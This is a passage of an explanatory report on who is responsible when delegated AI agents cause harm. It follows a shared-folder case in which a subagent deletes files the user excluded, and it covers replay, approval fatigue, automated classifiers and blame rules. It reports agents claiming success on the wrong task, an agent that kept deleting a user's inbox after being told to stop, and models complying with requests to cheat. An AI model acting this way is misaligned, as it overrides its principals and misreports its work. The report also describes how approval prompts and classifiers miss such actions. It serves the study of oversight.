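| GPT-4.1 mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
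| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% |

When the GPT agents were wrong, removing the clause cut the share of the auditor's answers that matched one of their suspicions from 94.4% to 3.4%, and the auditor's accuracy rose by 41.2 points. But its accuracy fell by 14.7 points when the agents were right, because it lost useful information. Removing the clause therefore improves overall accuracy only if the GPT agents are wrong more than 14.7/(41.2 + 14.7), or about 26%, of the time. For the Claude Haiku agents the threshold is about 25%, and they were wrong 27% of the time, which fits Arslan's finding that the auditor's overall accuracy barely changed with those agents.

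For the GPT agents, the table implies an overall gain of about 19 points, but Arslan reports a rise of 9.5 points, from 26.0% to 35.5%. The two calculations probably cover different sets of cases.

Arslan repeated the test with two more capable auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found the same weakness. Where the agents were wrong, removing the clause raised accuracy by 8.5 to 39.0 points. In a second simulation, based on software delivery, the gains were 47.7 and 61.1 points, and accuracy did not clearly fall where the agents were right. Both settings were artificial, and Arslan decided to test the clause only after the main study was under way.

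In cases without a defect, the auditor never accused anyone when all the agents stayed silent (0 of 7,996 cases). When one agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with the GPT agents and 62.6% with Claude Haiku. In the shared folder, C, B and A all reported success, so an auditor relying on their reports would have had no accusation to follow and might well have found nothing wrong. If B's company had added that it suspected C, the auditor would probably have blamed C. Arslan suggests recording observations and conclusions in separate fields of each report, so that an employer can withhold the conclusions from its auditor.

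### Running the failure again

Reading a log can't establish that one step caused another. An event that often appears in failed runs may be a symptom or just common in difficult tasks. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that an investigator who blames something in an agent's history should change only that and run the agent again.

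To test B's omission, an investigator would:

1. Restore a copy of the folder and the agents' settings as they were just before B wrote to C.
2. Run C several times with B's original message.
3. Restore the copy each time and run C equally often with a message that includes the exception.
4. Compare how often the auditors' files survive.

The runs need repeating because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If C kept the files in 18 of 20 runs with the exception and in only 1 of 20 without it, that would be strong evidence that B's omission of the exception caused the deletion. If C deleted them in most runs either way, the omission would matter much less, because C would probably have ignored the exception even if B had passed it on.

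Several research tools already work roughly like this. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, which changes an intermediate state and checks whether the failure disappears. Another tool, Causal Agent Replay, keeps the recorded actions before a chosen step and reruns everything after it to estimate how often each outcome occurs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that its developer has validated it on only two artificial examples. In Chen and colleagues' test, replay raised step accuracy modestly, from 30.3% to 33.3%.

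The restored state also has to match the original. If copying the folder resets each file's last-opened date, C will find no old files to delete, and the replay will wrongly suggest that the files were safe. The investigator has to restore the folder to its state before the deletion, because a corrected message can't save files that are already gone.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random and a fixed program took the place of the model. At a failure rate of 5%, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states. At a rate of 20%, it differed in 20 of the 24. The saved states looked identical to the originals, but they left out the position of the random number generator, which determined when a tool would fail. When they saved that position as well, every restored run matched the original.

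Five copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, even when all five differed from the original. An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have concluded that the replay was accurate. The task's final grade was the same in every run, so checking the outcome alone would also have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such differences would change the behaviour of a real model. They recommend that anyone who relies on a replay first run it without changes and report how closely it matches the original. None of the replay methods they surveyed did so.

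### Scoring each party's contribution

Replay gives an estimate of how much one change affects the outcome, which an investigator could turn into a score. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define a party's causal contribution as

κ = Pr(harm in the actual run) − Pr(harm with that party's decisions removed or neutralised).

The parties are people and companies, so suppose different companies supply B and C, and that in replays the auditors' files are lost with probability 0.95. That probability falls to 0.05 if B passes on the exception, and to 0.10 if C asks before deleting any marked file. The contribution of B's company is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and that of C's company is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85.

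The scores add up to 1.75, so they aren't shares of the blame. Each score measures only whether a change by that party would have prevented the harm, and here either change would have been enough. The scores also depend on what "neutralised" means. If it means that C carries out its instruction as an ordinary agent would, C's contribution is close to zero.

Hu and colleagues divide responsibility among the parties that could reasonably have foreseen the harm, in proportion to each party's contribution. Any responsibility not assigned to those parties goes to institutions such as regulators and standards bodies. If institutions got none, B's company would get 51% and C's 49%, or B's would get 100% if an assessor decided that C's couldn't have foreseen the problem. If the assessor counted both companies but assigned 20% to institutions, B's company would get 41% and C's 39%.

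Hu and colleagues also propose a responsibility tensor, a table with an entry for each combination of party, harm and kind of responsibility, such as law, standards or everyday practice. A party's overall score for a harm is the weighted average of its entries. Suppose B's company has 0.8 for practice and 0.2 for standards, and C's company has the reverse. With equal weights, both score 0.5. If practice gets 80% of the weight, B's company scores 0.68 and C's scores 0.32, although the evidence is the same.

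People have to choose these weights and decide what each party should have foreseen. Hu and colleagues accept this and argue that writing the weights down at least shows where people disagree. This is a reasonable defence, provided the parties agree on the weights before anything goes wrong. After the files have gone, each company could argue for the weights that suit it. (Whether a party that contributed to a harm should also answer for it is a matter for a later section.)

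The experiments in the paper provide only indirect support for the scores. Hu and colleagues trained monitors to predict from the early part of a run whether an agent would fail, and the monitors did much better than chance in four sets of tasks. But this tests only the first half of the formula, because the monitors didn't estimate how likely the harm would have been without a particular party, which is the half that identifies a cause. In a web browsing example, Hu and colleagues link an irrelevant search to a developer who hadn't limited what the agent could look up, but they don't rerun the task with those limits in place.

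## How human oversight works across a chain

Replaying a failure can't bring back the auditors' files, but a person who stopped C before it ran the command could have saved them. That person would have needed to see the pending action, understand it against the original request, have time to judge it, and be able to stop it. Delegation makes each of these harder in its own way. (Later sections cover what the law requires of overseers and whether someone who only clicked "approve" should take the blame.)

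### What the overseer has to see

Suppose C must ask the employee before deleting anything, and it sends a prompt to delete 400 files. The number looks plausible, since the employee asked for a clean-up and doesn't know how many old files the folder holds. The prompt doesn't show that 30 of the 400 carry the auditors' mark. To know to refuse, the employee would have to remember the exception, suspect that it had been lost, and open the list.

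People can oversee an agent in several ways, such as by approving a plan, confirming a transaction or inspecting the result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that they see different information in each case. Someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a command. In a chain, the employee who approves C's command has the opposite problem of not seeing the instruction behind it.

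Many prompts don't show the details either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. C's command could be a single line that finds and deletes old files without showing how many there are or what they are called.

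A better approval prompt would show that the command will delete 400 files, including 30 marked for the auditors, next to the sentence in which the employee asked to keep those 30. The employee could then refuse the command in seconds. The harness already has the employee's original message, and ordinary software can count the marked files.

### How the question reaches a person

When a background subagent in Claude Code needs permission, the prompt appears in the main session with the subagent's name. The user can press Esc to refuse that one tool call, but the subagent keeps running and can try another command. According to Anthropic, the main conversation shows each delegation as a row with the subagent's name and a short task description. A row that reads "file-cleaner (Clean up shared folder)" would look the same whether or not the full task included the exception.

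Permission granted for the rest of a session covers every agent in it, even though the user has judged only one command from one agent with one instruction. If the employee approves C's first harmless deletion this way, the same permission applies to A, B and a subagent that starts an hour later with a different task. With 20 subagents running, one click can remove a class of approval prompts for all of them.

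Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users have run Claude Code in bypassPermissions mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode.

After the work, the user sees only a summary unless they look for the full transcripts. When a background subagent finishes successfully, Claude Code immediately removes its row from the panel, and the user has 30 seconds to open its transcript from the task list. A subagent that completes the wrong task, as C did, still counts as successful. The transcript files stay on disk for 30 days by default, so they may be gone by the time the auditors request documents.

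### How many decisions one person can make

If N subagents each send a reviewer r prompts an hour and each decision takes t seconds, the decisions take up N × r × t / 3,600 of the reviewer's hour. Twenty subagents, Claude Code's default limit, would fill the hour if each sent six prompts and each decision took 30 seconds.

| Subagents | Seconds per decision | Decisions an hour | Share of the reviewer's hour |
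|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 25% |
| 20 | 8 | 120 | 27% |
| 20 | 30 | 120 | 100% |
| 20 | 120 | 120 | 400% |

Two minutes is a reasonable allowance for reading a command and comparing it with the original request. At that pace, one person can keep up with only five subagents. Some decisions take far longer, such as one that requires reading 400 file names, which takes more than 13 minutes at two seconds each.

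Subagents have to wait when their questions need more than 100% of the reviewer's time. Suppose 40 subagents each work for ten minutes between questions, and the reviewer takes 30 seconds per decision. Answering each subagent once takes 20 minutes, so the subagents are idle at least half the time and get about as much work done as 20 would.

Reviewers can avoid a queue by deciding faster. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people to approve every action of a simulated assistant, and they spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for activity that outruns human review, and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails.

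Most people don't yet supervise this many agents. In Codex data from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), about two thirds of organisational and individual users never had two threads working at once, and most of the others never had more than two. In another group, though, 28.6% had run five or more at once. These figures are for separate threads, so they may understate the number of agents if a thread has subagents.

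*ParallelPilot* (2026) describes how people manage several coding agents at once. They improvised setups with terminal windows and extra monitors. Some kept two to four sessions side by side, in windows so small that they easily missed details, while others gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. With every arrangement, looking away even briefly often meant missing an update. Having one place to check on every agent and step in helped. Claude Code offers something similar by sending all prompts to the main session, though this doesn't reduce the number of decisions.

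### What people do with approval prompts

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that about 70% reported paying close attention to permissions, although only 31% reviewed changes step by step. Anthropic's usage data shows that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that users are less careful than the survey suggests, because most of the commands were probably safe to approve.

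Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 120 prompts an hour, a reviewer would reach the fiftieth in 25 minutes.

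The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an employee with real files to lose. Anthropic was also comparing them with a feature it wanted to make the default. Still, a refusal rate this low would be worrying even if people were three times as careful with their own files.

Yan got better results from 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, including the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet. People who had to approve every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time, perhaps because there were few prompts and each described the action's consequences in plain language. Even so, 12 of 34 approved deleting the timesheet.

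In a second group, a model screened the 18 actions first and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users still approved those seven 46% of the time, allowing them to go ahead.

A third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unwanted actions they were asked about. Writing a rule may have made people feel protected, but the study didn't test this. Yan recruited extra participants for this group alone, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

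People also struggle to find mistakes in finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the checks that participants could run. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Better programmers found more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

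A visible failure made participants more alert, though apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. With only 11 defects in the second group, the size of the drop is uncertain. The shared folder is also a hidden defect, because all three agents report success and nothing prompts the employee to look more closely.

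Laboratory tasks only approximate real supervision, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on artificial tasks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), for example, people oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent by watching a video. Letting the video play counted as approval and skipping counted as disagreement, so their mistakes had no consequences for them.

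### Approving the plan or each action

Approving a plan catches a misunderstood goal before any agent acts on it. People seem to take plans more seriously than individual prompts, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission requests. (Some of those rejections may simply reflect a preference for another approach.)

In the shared folder example, plan approval would have caught the missing exception only if the plan was written after the exception was dropped. A's plan would probably have included the exception, because A had the full request. The employee would have approved that plan, and B would still have dropped the exception. A plan from C would have exposed the omission. Approval can also be the last decision a person makes. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that a user who approves a plan in Claude Code can choose to review each edit, but the first option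 normally lets the work continue under automated review. If the user started the session with bypassPermissions enabled, the first option turns off all further prompts.

Requiring approval for each action would have shown the employee C's command. In theory, this design has the broadest coverage, but it depends on the reviewer's attention, which runs out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them, as a core weakness. It also cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers causing this fatigue on purpose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that even rested reviewers are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own, and an approval prompt always begins with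 the agent's proposed action.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person about more actions can make oversight less safe. As a rough illustration based on Anthropic's figures, suppose one of 120 prompts in an hour is dangerous, and the reviewer catches danger 17% of the time in the first 50 prompts and 5% of the time after that. The chance of catching it is (50 × 0.17 + 70 × 0.05) / 120, or 10%. If a filter that recognises 89% of dangerous commands passes only ten prompts to the reviewer, the chance rises to 0.89 × 0.17, or 15%, with a twelfth as many prompts to review. Both chances are low, and in this example it would be much safer to let the filter block commands itself.

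### Approving only what can't be undone

Asking the reviewer to approve only irreversible actions reduces the load. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls from its developer interface and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, if 20 subagents each made 100 tool calls an hour, the reviewer would see about 16 prompts an hour, which would take eight minutes at 30 seconds each. However, Claude classified the calls and could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering. An office assistant that sends emails all day would have a higher share of irreversible actions.

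The harness has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Deleting a file can be reversed if the storage service keeps a copy. Claude Code's acceptEdits mode runs the ordinary delete command without prompting the user when the files are inside the working directory. If the shared folder had been the working directory, C could have deleted all 400 files this way.

The Singapore Consensus describes a more graduated scheme used by Operator. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

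Yan's result for the timesheet suggests that singling out irreversible actions isn't enough, since more than a third of the people who approved each action allowed a permanent deletion that nobody had asked for. Making the action reversible may be better. If C could only move files to a holding folder that empties after 60 days, the employee could undo a mistaken approval before then.

### Automated review

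In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Terminal and VS Code sessions now start in this mode unless the user or employer chooses another. The classifier first makes a quick decision to block or allow, and Anthropic has it reason at length only about the actions that this first stage flags. For a subagent, it checks at three points:

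1. Before the subagent starts, it reads the task description and can refuse the delegation.
2. While the subagent works, it reviews actions by the same rules as in the main conversation.
3. When the subagent finishes, it reviews the work and the final report. If it finds a problem, the parent still receives the report, with a warning at the top.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

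The strongest evidence for this design comes from the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked six that the classifier allowed, so having a person also review everything it let through would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions. In a test with synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

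Most of this evidence concerns obviously dangerous actions. C's command is harder to judge because the employee did ask for a deletion, and the command is wrong only for the files the employee excluded. The classifier treats a limit the user states in the conversation as a reason to block, so it might have stopped C if it had the employee's message. However, Claude Code removes the results of tool calls from what it sends to the classifier, so that hostile text in a file can't influence the decision. Those results may be the only record of which files carry the auditors' mark. The classifier could then have the employee's rule but not the information needed to detect that the command breaks it.

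The classifier might have blocked C anyway, because its default rules cover irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Anthropic warns that the classifier can also lose a stated limit when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, and recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. This is a drawback because an agent's question can reveal a doubt that neither the user nor a classifier would have had. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

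### Sampling the logs

An employer can also read some of the traces after the work is done. If ten of 1,000 clean-ups lost an exception, a 5% random sample would have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including at least one of them. The reviewer would still have to notice the problem, and if reviewers spot 39% of hidden defects, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 18%.

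The employer could do better by reading every trace with a large deletion and only a few of the rest. Reviewers need to see the task messages as well as the actions. Reviewing a trace afterwards can't save its files, but if the same mistake keeps turning up, the employer can change the set-up.

None of the studies above tested log sampling directly, but one result from Dissanayake and colleagues suggests it may have another benefit. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the last three, and their rate of fixing hidden defects rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the rise, but if feedback helped, an employer could use sampled logs to show reviewers what they had missed.

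### Stopping a chain

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Both instructions were text that the model could fail to follow. A reliable stop command has to run in the harness so that it works whatever the model does.

In Claude Code, if the user stops a subagent from the task list and Claude then sends it a message, the harness blocks the message and returns a notice that the agent was cancelled. If Claude stopped the subagent, a later message from Claude restarts it. A user who asks Claude to stop a subagent therefore has less control than one who stops it directly. A subagent can also finish its turn and leave a shell command running in the background.

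To stop a whole chain, the harness has to prevent new subagents from starting, cancel the existing ones at every level, end the commands they started, and keep them from resuming. The harness can't do this for an agent at another company, but the employer can revoke that agent's access token. The storage service will then refuse further deletions if it checks the token each time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists revoking credentials and restoring a safe state among the things an overseer must be able to do.

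Even a stop command that works perfectly can arrive too late, because a single delete command may remove 400 files within seconds. If the harness limited C to deleting one file every two seconds, the job would take over 13 minutes, and an employee who stopped it after one minute would lose at most 30 files.

Experienced users seem to rely more on interruption. In Anthropic's February data, newer users fully auto-approved Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring, and argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The interpretation is plausible, but interruptions aren't always a sign of good oversight. The most common reason users interrupted was to add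 missing context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data doesn't show how often users stopped a harmful action in time.

### Whether delegation weakens oversight

When A works alone, a person watching it sees the request and the command in the same conversation. In the chain, two messages between agents separate the request from the command, and the employee normally sees neither message. More agents also means more prompts, from subagents whose instructions the employee hasn't read. Being ready to intervene doesn't help much if nothing looks wrong, so Anthropic's argument for monitoring is weaker in a case like the shared folder.

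However, a handoff produces a written description of the task, which a single agent may never write. When A works alone, it can misread the request and go straight to a command. B's message to C describes the job in a few lines of ordinary language, where someone who knows the request can spot a missing exception more easily than in a shell command. Reading both messages in the chain might take a minute, compared with 13 minutes for the file names. Each handoff is also a natural point for a check. Claude Code, for example, reviews a task before the subagent starts.

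That review screens for dangerous tasks, though, and an instruction to delete files that haven't been opened for a year may not seem dangerous. Crediting delegation with this checkpoint is also somewhat circular, since B's message needed checking only because B had rewritten the request.

The better argument for delegation is that one agent can do the work and another, such as the reviewer suggested in the section on costs, can check it. A checker with a fresh context isn't already committed to C's approach. But if it starts from B's message instead of the employee's, it will compare C's list with the wrong instruction and approve all 400 files.

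The chain from A to B to C has the oversight drawbacks without these benefits, because nobody reads the handoffs and no agent checks another's work. An orchestrator that shows its task messages to the user and sends the original request to a separate checker might well be easier to oversee than one agent working alone. None of the studies above had people supervise the same job done both ways. To test this directly, researchers could remove an exception from half of the runs in each arrangement, then count the wrong deletions the overseers stopped and measure how long they took.

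## Who should answer for what a delegated agent does

Suppose nobody stopped C, and the employer now has to spend $10,000 to reconstruct the 30 files that the auditors need. It will want to know what caused the loss, who is to blame, and who should pay to repair it. These questions can have different answers. Someone who trips at a friend's house and breaks a vase has caused the damage and perhaps ought to replace it, but nobody would blame them for tripping.

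In the shared folder, B's message and C's command together caused the loss. Blame also requires a fault, such as carelessness, by a person or a company. A party that did nothing wrong can still have a duty to repair the harm, for example because it promised to cover such losses. Most of what follows assumes that different companies supply A, B and C. An employer that runs all three agents itself has nobody else to recover the loss from, although it can still ask which of its own people made a mistake.

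### The problem of many hands

Many people contributed to the deletion of the auditors' files, but none of them decided to delete the files. An engineer designed the software so that C received only B's message. An administrator at the employer let agents delete files without approval. Someone chose C's supplier, and a research team trained B's model.

So many officials contribute to a government policy that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, explains why the two obvious solutions are unfair. Blaming individuals can punish people who couldn't have prevented the outcome, while blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, however much each contributed.

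Thompson replies that the ordinary tests of individual responsibility cover more cases than people assume. A person is responsible if their act or omission helped cause the outcome and they didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it comes from negligence, and an executive can be responsible without having foreseen the exact mistake, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable. B's company could not have known that B would drop the exception for the auditors, but it should have known that models sometimes drop exceptions when they shorten a request.

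He also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. If it excused one person, it would excuse all the others, and nobody would be responsible. C's company therefore can't escape responsibility by pointing out that any other agent would have deleted the same 400 files. A better defence is that C's instruction mentioned no exception.

Thompson concedes that these tests have a limit, because the harm in a large disaster can exceed everything that the individuals at fault could reasonably answer for. He therefore proposes naming people in advance who must look for flaws in how an organisation works and get them corrected. They need enough independence to resist pressure and enough inside knowledge to spot problems, which he admits can conflict. The employer could give one engineer this job for messages between agents. If the engineer knew about a lost exception and did nothing,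 a second one would be the engineer's fault, even though the first might be nobody's in particular. This works only if the engineer has some authority over the software, which is unlikely if B belongs to another company.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that when a machine can learn, there may be nobody who is responsible for what it does. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which sets out how the machine will behave. The operator answers for the results if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for them if it doesn't.

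A machine that learns while it runs has no such manual. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in a building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible, because nobody has enough control over what such a machine does.

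The argument only partly fits AI agents. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before release, so B's model probably hadn't changed since its release. But nobody could have predicted the exact sentence B wrote to C, and no manual lists what B will do with every request.

However, a company can control a risk without predicting each outcome. B's company can measure how often B drops restrictions, and it can make its software attach the original request to every message. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical reply in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But Thompson's standard doesn't require a guarantee. A company that knows its product fails once in a hundred jobs can decide whether to sell it, and it can warn its customers and set money aside.

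Matthias also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Even if nobody is to blame for B's sentence, somebody can still have a duty to pay the $10,000. He notes that society already spreads the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance. Nearly twenty years later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which suggests he had come to see the gap as at least partly a problem of power.

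### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a human operator who is blamed for a failure they had little control over, while the technology is still seen as working properly. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and within two weeks a front-page headline blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the plant's filters. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian,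 and that the car's built-in automatic braking didn't work while Uber's software was driving.

In the shared folder example, an employee who approved C's command could end up in the same position. Whether the employee deserves blame depends on what the approval prompt showed. If it showed only a line of code and was one of a hundred similar prompts, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the approval process. If it listed the 30 marked files next to the employee's own request to keep them, and the employee had time to read it, the employee shares the blame.

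A fair objection to Elish is that operators are sometimes careless. Reports raised the question of whether Uber's safety driver had been looking at her phone or streaming media. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that not every failure creates a crumple zone. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Blame fell on the manufacturer, partly because months of inquiry had identified the fault before the press reported it. Similarly, an employer that reads the trace before looking for someone to blame is less likely to blame the employee just for being nearest.

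### How people behave when they can delegate

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people can avoid blame by delegating. Students in Zurich played in groups of four with 20 points to divide, each worth about $2.40. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points to each of the first two players and 1 to each of the other two. In some versions, the first player could leave the choice to the second. One of the last two players could then give up 1 point to deduct up to 7 points from the others.

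When the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair split, receivers punished mainly the second player and almost spared the first. First players seem to have expected this, because they delegated three times as often when receivers could punish as when they couldn't. In a version with ten rounds, receivers didn't begin to punish delegating players more, and delegation became more common.

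Another version replaced the second player with a computerised die, which produced the unfair split 40% of the time and could not be punished. First players who delegated to the die still avoided some punishment, though less than those who delegated to a person, and the blame they avoided fell on no one else.

The second player in the main experiment had a real choice, unlike an agent that just forwards a request. Oexl and Grossman (2013) studied intermediaries who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. When a selfish player acted through such an intermediary instead of choosing directly, receivers punished the player less and the intermediary more. Pure messengers don't always reduce the decision maker's punishment. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, a spokesperson announced some unfair decisions. Where there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both the spokesperson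 and the decision maker more.

People may also behave worse when they delegate. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked participants to report ten die rolls that only they could see, and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it. The first study assigned 597 people to one of these methods. The second, with 801 people, let those in the machine groups choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Honesty was almost the same in both studies:

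| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Personally | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The dial allowed people to ask for profit without telling the machine to lie. Ordinary written instructions, which are closer to how people use assistants, produced much less cheating. About a quarter of these instructions asked for some dishonesty, and the researchers found no clear difference between instructions for machines and those for people. When asked to cheat fully, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, although they earned more by complying. Current models may behave differently.

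These experiments show how people assign blame and respond to temptation, but not who should answer for the outcome. Receivers may have been too lenient with first players, who knew that delegating could produce the unfair split and could have prevented it. A rule that copied this leniency would also encourage people to delegate to avoid blame. On the other hand, receivers may have been right to focus on a second player who freely chose to take more. C made no comparable choice, so even on that view the results give little reason to blame C's company for the deleted files.

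### Four rules for dividing responsibility

The four rules below assign responsibility for the deleted files differently. The second row uses the causal-contribution scores from the section on tracing failures, and the last assumes a contract under which A's company owes at most $500.

| Rule | Who bears the $10,000 |
|---|---|
| The party that delegated answers for everything downstream | B's company, after A's company has compensated the employer |
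| Responsibility follows causal contribution | B's company about $5,100, C's company about $4,900 |
| Responsibility follows the power to prevent the harm | B's company and the employer, in shares that someone has to judge |
| A contract fixes responsibility in advance | The employer $9,500, A's company $500 |

Under the first rule, claims pass from one agreement to the next. As Tomašev and colleagues describe it, A's company would hold B's company liable, and B's company would seek recourse from C's. No company could excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. B's company couldn't pass on this loss, because C did what B asked.

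A's company should pay under this rule because it chose B, whereas the employer may not have known that B existed. The strongest objection is that A's company neither made nor saw the error, but having to pay doesn't mean it was at fault. A's company can also recover the money from B's company, unless B's company is bankrupt. The rule shouldn't extend to the employee, who may not have known that A would delegate at all.

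Tomašev and colleagues also want each agent to verify the work of the one below and pass signed confirmations up the chain. But B could truthfully confirm that C had met the specification B had sent it. A would catch the mistake only if it compared that specification with the original request.

If the cost is divided by causal contribution, C's company owes almost half, although C followed its instruction. Under the foreseeability test that Hu and colleagues apply, the company could owe nothing. That test is based on what a reasonably informed party in the same role would have expected, so a company can't protect itself by failing to test or document its product.

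Causal contribution is also hard to establish in the earlier example where B told two agents to clear the whole folder, because correcting either message alone wouldn't have saved the files. Thompson, borrowing from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had the other act been absent, which makes both messages causes.

Under the third rule, B's company is responsible because it could have attached the original request to B's message, and the employer is responsible because it could have kept deleted files for 60 days. This rule may discourage safeguards, because a company that adds a stop button gains the power to prevent harm and so has to pay if nobody presses it. To avoid this, the rule has to base responsibility on the power a party should have had as well as the power it did have. It also has to exclude power that a party holds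 formally but can't use in practice, or it will create new moral crumple zones.

A contract is quicker to apply and lets each company include the risk in its price. But a powerful company can write the terms in its own favour, and the contract doesn't bind anyone who never agreed to it. If the deleted files belonged to a client, the client's claim shouldn't depend on a deal between A's company and B's. Contracts should divide the loss among the companies without reducing what outsiders can claim.

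The first rule seems the best starting point for repair because it gives the employer one company to deal with. The suppliers can then divide the cost by contract or by how much each contributed to the harm. The power to prevent harm is a better guide to blame because it directs attention to what each party should have done differently.

### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues worry that in a long chain, nobody will be accountable for the final action, since a user can't reasonably check agents several steps away. They propose liability firebreaks, named after the strips of cleared land that stop a fire from spreading. At points that a contract fixes in advance, an agent must either:

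1. accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or
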